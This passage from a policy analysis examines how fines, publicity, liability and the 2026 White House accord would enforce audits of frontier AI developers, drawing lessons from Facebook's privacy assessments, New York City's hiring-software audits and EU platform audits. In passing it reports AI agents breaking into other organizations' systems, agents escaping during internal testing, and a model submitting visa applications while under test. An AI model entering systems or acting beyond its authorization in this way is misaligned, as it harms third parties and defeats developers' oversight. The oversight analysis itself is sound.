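| EU: 3% of revenue or €15 million | about 11 days | 11 days ($600 million) |

The difference is greatest for the largest developers. With the same 8% chance of punishment and the same 20% rise in revenue from a new model, the $20 billion company would offset its expected Illinois fine by releasing the model about ten minutes early. Its expected EU fine would be $48 million, which would take more than four days of extra revenue to offset. The actual chance of an EU fine may be quite different, since the Commission has its own investigators and doesn't depend on an auditor's report.

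The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses access to a model or supplies incorrect information. Unlike Illinois, it can ask for a correction. It may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the power to fine these developers. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk uses of AI, so the power should now be in force. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. A first fine could still take a long time, because the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before deciding.

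### Publicity, customers and investors

A published finding can cost a developer far more than the fine if it lowers the company's valuation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A 1% fall from $2 trillion would be $20 billion, or 20,000 times the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois.

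However, investors may not react that way. On 29 September 2026, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from staff. Some months after those warnings, OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' systems. On the day of the article, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Safety did have some effect on its financial plans, as its chief executive said that it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But if leaked warnings about real break-ins don't deter investors, an audit finding about a late signature probably won't either.

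Business customers could apply more targeted pressure. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that executives use assessments to decide which AI products to buy and deploy. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so this is partly a sales pitch, but it fits how companies already buy software. Many software companies buy a security report called SOC 2 because customers ask for one, although no general law requires it. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, now has a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with a certification of AI agents, including quarterly tests. A bank's contract could require a developer to disclose any material deviation and then allow the bank to cancel. If customers worth 5% of revenue cancelled, the $500 million company would lose $25 million a year.

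An insurer that covers AI risks could raise the developer's premium after a bad audit report. It could also contest a claim if the developer had misdescribed its safety controls when applying for the policy.

Liability for false statements may be the most useful of these pressures, because an audit makes such statements easier to prove. Illinois excuses a false claim of compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. A chief executive who says in January that every model went through review may honestly believe it, but repeating the claim is much harder to excuse after the auditor reports in September that one model did not. If the company has listed shares, investors who relied on the claim may also be able to sue, and their losses could be far larger than a $1 million fine. A company can most easily avoid this liability by saying very little about compliance, but customers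 and journalists may notice that it has stopped short of claiming to comply.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", includes outside audits but no penalty. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the government's later statement lists as SpaceX.

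The companies promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack or enter other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

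The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An audit against a developer's own framework has the same weakness, but Illinois at least requires the framework to cover ten subjects, and the accord has no such requirement. The four commitments also give no role to a regulator or the public, so a bad report could go to the board committee and no further.

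The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government on 3 December. The commitments below come from Stan and from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety | its size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an external auditor | who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
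| 31 December 2026 | announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | how long the timetable may be |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls | who decides whether they are adequate |
| 31 January 2027 | aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | what follows if the company has not complied |

An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards to audit against. The board committee could hold its first review that same month, before the auditor has found anything. As of 6 December, there were no reports that any of the six had appointed an auditor under the accord. Anthropic already works with METR and Accenture, and OpenAI with four outside assessors, so both companies could perhaps meet the deadline by naming one of these organizations.

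Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as treating the job as done, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

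Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks self-policing cannot work while developers race one another and the public bears the consequences, so he wants "robust legal liability" and regulation. Desai, an auditor, complains more narrowly that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap they describe is real, though both would profit from rules that favour established audit firms.

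The best argument for the accord is that it took effect quickly, without a legislature. Six companies that have each hired an auditor and set up a board committee will also find it harder to claim that compulsory audits are impossible.

The government could also use other powers to punish a company that ignored the accord. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceptive practices, would help lead the administration's AI task force. The task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it then told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not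 be tolerated". A developer may well fear a repeat of June's sudden restrictions on two Anthropic models more than a $1 million fine. But a sanction left to officials' discretion is hard to predict, and officials could use it against a company they dislike while sparing one that did worse.

State law may also help enforce the accord, to a limited extent. From January 2027, Illinois forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A signatory could be sued there for falsely claiming a good audit result, but not for failing to finish an audit if it openly admitted this, at least until the state's own audit requirement took effect.

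### Whether a clean audit should protect the developer

If a developer's model contributes to a disaster, the victims can sue for negligence, and the developer may argue in its defense that an independent auditor found its procedures in order. Illinois gives this defense no special weight, since its act doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other laws. California abandoned the idea of presuming that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and now lets courts consider an audit without being bound by it.

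Supporters of stronger protection can argue that, without it, developers are punished for being honest with auditors. If a developer tells its auditor about a skipped review, the finding may be published and a victim's lawyer may then quote it, while a developer that kept quiet would have a cleaner record. Protection would give companies a reason to be open with auditors, and perhaps to pay for a more thorough audit than the law requires. It would also make the law more predictable. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a company that can't tell what a court will consider careful has less reason to pay for any particular precaution.

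An Illinois audit tests whether a company kept its own promises, whereas a court in a negligence case has to decide whether the company was careful enough. A developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and still be negligent. The audit also may not concern the conduct that caused the harm. In the class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A clean audit of OpenAI's procedure for public releases would provide almost no evidence about agents that escaped during internal testing, yet under a broad liability shield the plaintiffs would have to overcome it.

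Protection would also make a lenient auditor much more valuable to a developer. Suppose a developer faces a $200 million lawsuit that it has a 30% chance of losing. If a clean report cut that chance to 10%, the developer's expected loss would fall from $60 million to $20 million. The report would therefore be worth $40 million to the developer, more than 25 times the price of a $1.5 million audit. This seems a decisive reason not to offer broad protection as long as developers choose their own auditors.

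Under US securities law, a company that sells shares using a materially false registration statement is liable to investors even if an auditor approved the accounts. Its outside directors can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably relied on the auditor. A similar rule for AI would leave the developer liable but protect a board member who had read the audit reports and had no reason to doubt them.

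A state could encourage candour by reducing its own fines without limiting victims' claims. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of the fine for companies that discover a violation through regular audits, report it within 21 days and fix it, usually within 60 days. It can still take back what the company gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations found through legally required monitoring, so Illinois would have to adapt it for compulsory audits. The attorney general could, for example, promise a lower fine to a developer that reported a skipped review within three weeks, retested the model and had the auditor confirm the results. But the maximum fine is only $1 million, so the state can't offer a large reduction.

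## What earlier audit mandates on technology companies achieved

Regulators and legislatures required periodic outside checks of technology companies well before Illinois did. Three of these mandates have run long enough to produce evidence of what auditors find, what they miss and what officials do with the results.

| | Facebook's privacy assessments | New York City's hiring law | EU Digital Services Act |
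|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2012 | July 2023 | first reports in November 2024 |
| Who needs an audit | one company | employers that give certain software a large say in hiring | about 25 very large platforms and search engines |
| Interval | two years | one year | one year |
| What the auditor measures against | the company's own privacy programme | no pass mark; the auditor only calculates ratios | dozens of legal duties, some of them very open-ended |
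| Who sees the report | the Federal Trade Commission, and the public with redactions | anyone who can find it on the employer's website | the European Commission, and the public with redactions |
| Penalty | $5 billion settlement in 2019 | up to $1,500 per violation per day | up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled, and the FTC's final order in 2012 required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine the programme every two years for twenty years. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald.

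PwC concluded in its 2017 report that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels of assurance auditors usually give.

A year later, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, held data taken from Facebook through a personality quiz app. The app collected data about its users and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. The dates below for PwC's work come from ARN's *PwC had cleared Facebook privacy practices during leak period* and 9to5Mac.

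| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mostly 2014 | the app collects the data |
| 12 February 2015 | the period that PwC assessed begins |
| Late 2015 | Facebook learns of the misuse |
| 11 February 2017 | the assessed period ends |
| 12 April 2017 | PwC signs its report |
| March 2018 | newspapers reveal the scale of the affair |

Most of the harvesting was over before the assessed period began, though some accounts, such as CPO Magazine's, place it within that period. It is more damaging to the assessment that Facebook had known about the misuse for more than a year when PwC signed it. According to 9to5Mac, it isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC or was required to.

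PwC could have missed the problem even if it did its work carefully, because it tested the controls that Facebook's managers had described. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC as basing its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". Until 2015 Facebook let many apps collect data about a user's friends, so an assessor could have found every control working while an app took information about people who had never opened it.

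The public saw little of the evidence. EPIC, a privacy group, requested the 2017 assessment under freedom-of-information law and received a redacted copy (EPIC, 2018). William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this oversight "on the cheap".

In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order against Facebook, which a court approved the following April. Assessments still take place every two years, but the assessor must now rely mainly on its own fact-finding, sampling and tests rather than on managers' assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. If an outside app misuses the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report the incident to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it.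 Under that rule, PwC would have learned about Cambridge Analytica around the start of 2016.

The new arrangement seems to have worked better. In May 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it proposed tighter restrictions on the company, including a ban on profiting from minors' data. Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, rejected the accusations and went to court. The FTC had also imposed a more demanding programme by then, so the company had more requirements to meet, and the additional findings can't all be attributed to stricter assessment. Still, the FTC used the assessor's work to make a case against the company, which it could hardly have done with PwC's 2017 report.

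### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants. Each year, these employers must hire an independent auditor to check the software for race and gender bias. They must also post the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

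The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may therefore not need an audit, even if another employer using identical software does. Each employer decides whether the law covers its own use, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision.

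*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how the law worked in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They searched as determined job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and, with help from Consumer Reports, emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

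| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law, because only employers that used covered software had to publish one. If half of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used it, the 14 published audits would represent about 10% of those employers, and if only 14 used it, they would represent all of them. Outsiders don't know how many employers used the software, so they can't tell whether those without a published audit were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

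A missing report could mean that the employer used no such software, hadn't heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, had decided that the law didn't apply, or had kept an unfavourable audit private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One employer used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in the city. That may have protected applicants from biased software, but it wouldn't show up in a count of published audits. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its software.

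The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a good reason not to publish, because a ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, which could be much less than the cost of a discrimination case.

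Even the published reports were incomplete. The city's rules let employers omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and employers omitted about a fifth of the ratios for this reason. Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or its training data, and the audits describe past results without explaining them.

The city's own enforcement didn't fill these gaps. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, and the researchers knew of none when they published. Applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

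In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the department had missed. They also found that the department, like the students, had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing.

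DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the state Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the city agreed to most of them. It took two and a half years and a state audit to establish that the city's regulator had not looked hard enough for violations. Nobody yet knows whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

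The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on illegal and harmful material online. It places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, TikTok, Amazon and Wikipedia. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and follow many narrower rules about advertising, complaints and data. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

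The auditor gives a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion on the platform's compliance with each duty. If an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends corrections, and the platform must publish a response explaining what it has done to make them or why it refuses to.

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, 2025). The figures below come mainly from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG has an interest in the audits looking worthwhile, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

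| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion fully positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

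Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round, apparently because it includes the two that KPMG treats as having no overall opinion.

Unlike PwC, these auditors were evidently willing to fail their clients. But readers can learn very little from the overall opinions, because one failed duty is usually enough to make an opinion negative. If a platform has forty duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it has a 92% chance of failing at least one. A platform that sends some emails late can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignores serious risks. In 2025 the most commonly failed duty was telling people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported, and how they could challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative opinion on it.

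The opinions on single duties are more useful, and some improved sharply. Negative opinions on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, fell from between 13% and 25% in the first round to none in the second. Negative opinions on the public advertisement archives that platforms must keep fell from roughly 63% to 19%. Audits probably helped platforms fix specific, checkable faults like these, although the Commission was also investigating several platforms at the time, which would have given them another reason to improve.

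The overall fall in negative opinions is weaker evidence of better compliance. Four platforms joined in the second round, and X replaced a critical auditor. The percentages also leave out duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion, so withholding an opinion instead of giving a negative one improves the total. Auditors also reported in different ways. Wikipedia went from having no negative opinions to having the largest share of them, but in 2025 its auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that verdict once for every duty in the article.

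Platforms publish these results months after the audit year ends. For the year ending 31 May 2025, Google's statement to its auditor about the Google Play app store was dated 27 August (Google, 2025), and the platforms published their reports around the end of November. A breach during that year would therefore have become public about six to 18 months later. Platforms have up to three months after receiving an audit report to publish it. Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, and the pornography site XNXX had their first reports due in 2025 but had published nothing by December. In the third round, some documents were still missing on 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

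### Undefined standards and withheld opinions

The most important duties in the DSA are also the hardest to audit, because nobody has defined how much a platform must do to reduce a risk such as harm to civic debate. In 2025 auditors gave 87% of platforms a fully positive opinion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments. On reducing the risks, they gave 30% a fully positive opinion, 43% a positive opinion with comments and 9% a negative opinion, and they reached no conclusion on 17%.

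Albert read all the first-round reports and found that auditors mostly dealt with this uncertainty by checking platforms' procedures. For example, a platform must assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not say whether any particular feature should have triggered an assessment, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means. Platforms therefore write much of the standard that auditors then apply. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also found that platforms had defined some compliance benchmarks themselves.

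Auditors also disagreed about narrower duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked whether eight platforms let influencers label paid content. All eight passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it much less thoroughly than others. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined how auditors verified the data that all nineteen services in the first round of audits publish about themselves, and also found significant problems.

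Official guidance can make a negative opinion easier for an auditor to defend, because it provides a document to cite. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies compared their own practices with them in the 2026 round. Pornhub again refused to verify all its visitors' ages, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant for the second year running. FTI had been willing to give a negative opinion the first time, before the guidelines could have had much influence.

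Auditors have been most cautious about platforms under investigation. A trade group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised auditors that they should often give no opinion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. Auditors reason that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the main risk duties because of the Commission's investigations. So readers learn least from auditors about the platforms that have given the Commission most cause for concern.

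FTI ignored this advice when it audited X in the first round, and was the only auditor to give a negative opinion on the risk duties. Among other faults, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it. X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

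X may have had other reasons to change auditors, and many people think companies should change them regularly. But X's negative opinions on individual duties disappeared after the change. According to KPMG, BDO's opinions on these duties were all positive or positive with comments. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, whereas the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

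### Whether the Commission used the audits

The Commission has enforced the DSA fairly vigorously, but there is little sign that it needed the audits to do so. By the summer of 2026 it had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress a record €550 million (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). In December it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. It had opened all four cases before the platforms published their first audit reports in November 2024, so those reports can't have prompted the cases.

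Auditors also contributed little on the conduct at issue in these cases. The Commission fined AliExpress for failing to assess and reduce the risks of unsafe and counterfeit goods, but AliExpress's first auditor had given no opinion on those duties. Temu had published no audit by the end of 2025. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that stayed largely unchanged through four of Meta's annual assessments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram had declined to judge those assessments in the first round of audits.

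Instead, the Commission relies heavily on its own powers. According to KPMG, it had sent 58 formal requests for information by January 2026, and 15 of these had led to investigations. The requests most often concerned systemic risks, the subject on which auditors had been least willing to give a firm opinion. Albert points out that fines rest on the Commission's own legal findings, though the audits may inform its view of a platform. Officials may well find the audits useful in ways they haven't disclosed. But a company that received a negative opinion in 2024 has had little reason so far to think the opinion itself would lead to a fine.

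### Which lessons apply to AI developers

Illinois will mostly avoid New York City's problem of not knowing who owes an audit, because the few developers its law covers are nearly all well known. If OpenAI published no audit in 2028, outsiders would still know that it trains large models. It could be unclear whether a company near the thresholds owes an audit, because outsiders can't easily check how much computing power it used.

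A subtler form of null compliance is more likely. Suppose a developer's framework requires a safety review before "extensive" internal use of a model, and the audit report mentions no such review for a new coding agent. The developer may have skipped the review, or it may have decided that its use of the agent wasn't extensive. The auditor can prevent this confusion by listing the models that the developer judged to be outside each rule, along with the developer's reasons. New York City could have asked employers for a similar list.

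The Facebook case suggests that auditors should ask developers for a signed list of every known incident and suspected breach before fieldwork begins. The Illinois act doesn't expressly require a developer to disclose a problem the auditor hasn't asked about. A complete list would take little time to prepare, and a developer that left something out would find it hard to blame the auditor later.

The DSA reports show why an auditor should give a separate verdict on each promise. The Illinois standard is whether the developer "substantially complied", which avoids failing a company over one late email but could hide a serious breach in a generally good year. A table with one row per promise would let a state official see, for example, that a developer had kept 38 of its 40 promises and that one of the other two concerned biological weapons. The table would also make years easier to compare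 if it showed which promises the auditor had been unable to judge.

Auditors of AI developers may stay silent about matters under investigation, as the platforms' auditors did in Europe. An auditor of OpenAI who did the same could leave out the Hugging Face incident, because California's attorney general is investigating it. State officials should say in advance that an investigation doesn't excuse an auditor from reporting on the matter. The auditor can report what the evidence shows without predicting what a court will decide.

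Illinois should also copy the EU's requirement that companies publish a response to their auditors' recommendations and explain any they refuse to follow, which Illinois does not require of developers. X's refusal to follow FTI's recommendations is public because X had to publish such a response.

The Commission found violations without much help from auditors, but regulators are less likely to repeat that success with AI developers. An official can order a toy from AliExpress and test it, and researchers can count scam advertisements on Facebook. Outsiders have no similar way to spot a skipped safety review. The Commission also has investigators and can demand information, whereas Illinois has given its agency few comparable ways to check a developer's framework. Illinois will therefore depend on its auditors far more than the EU does, and a weak audit there would do more damage.

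The improvement between the DSA's first two rounds of audits is only partly encouraging for AI. Platforms improved most on duties that were the same for everyone and easy to check, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements. AI developers will have some similar duties, including publishing transparency reports on time. But each developer writes its own framework, so developers will learn less from one another's audits.

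OpenAI will soon be subject to the EU system as well. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and the additional duties apply from the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's first DSA audit could therefore appear around January 2028, when the Illinois duty begins. The audit will mainly cover the public service and its effects on users, such as illegal content and harm to minors, so the auditor will have little reason to examine a model that only OpenAI's staff can use.
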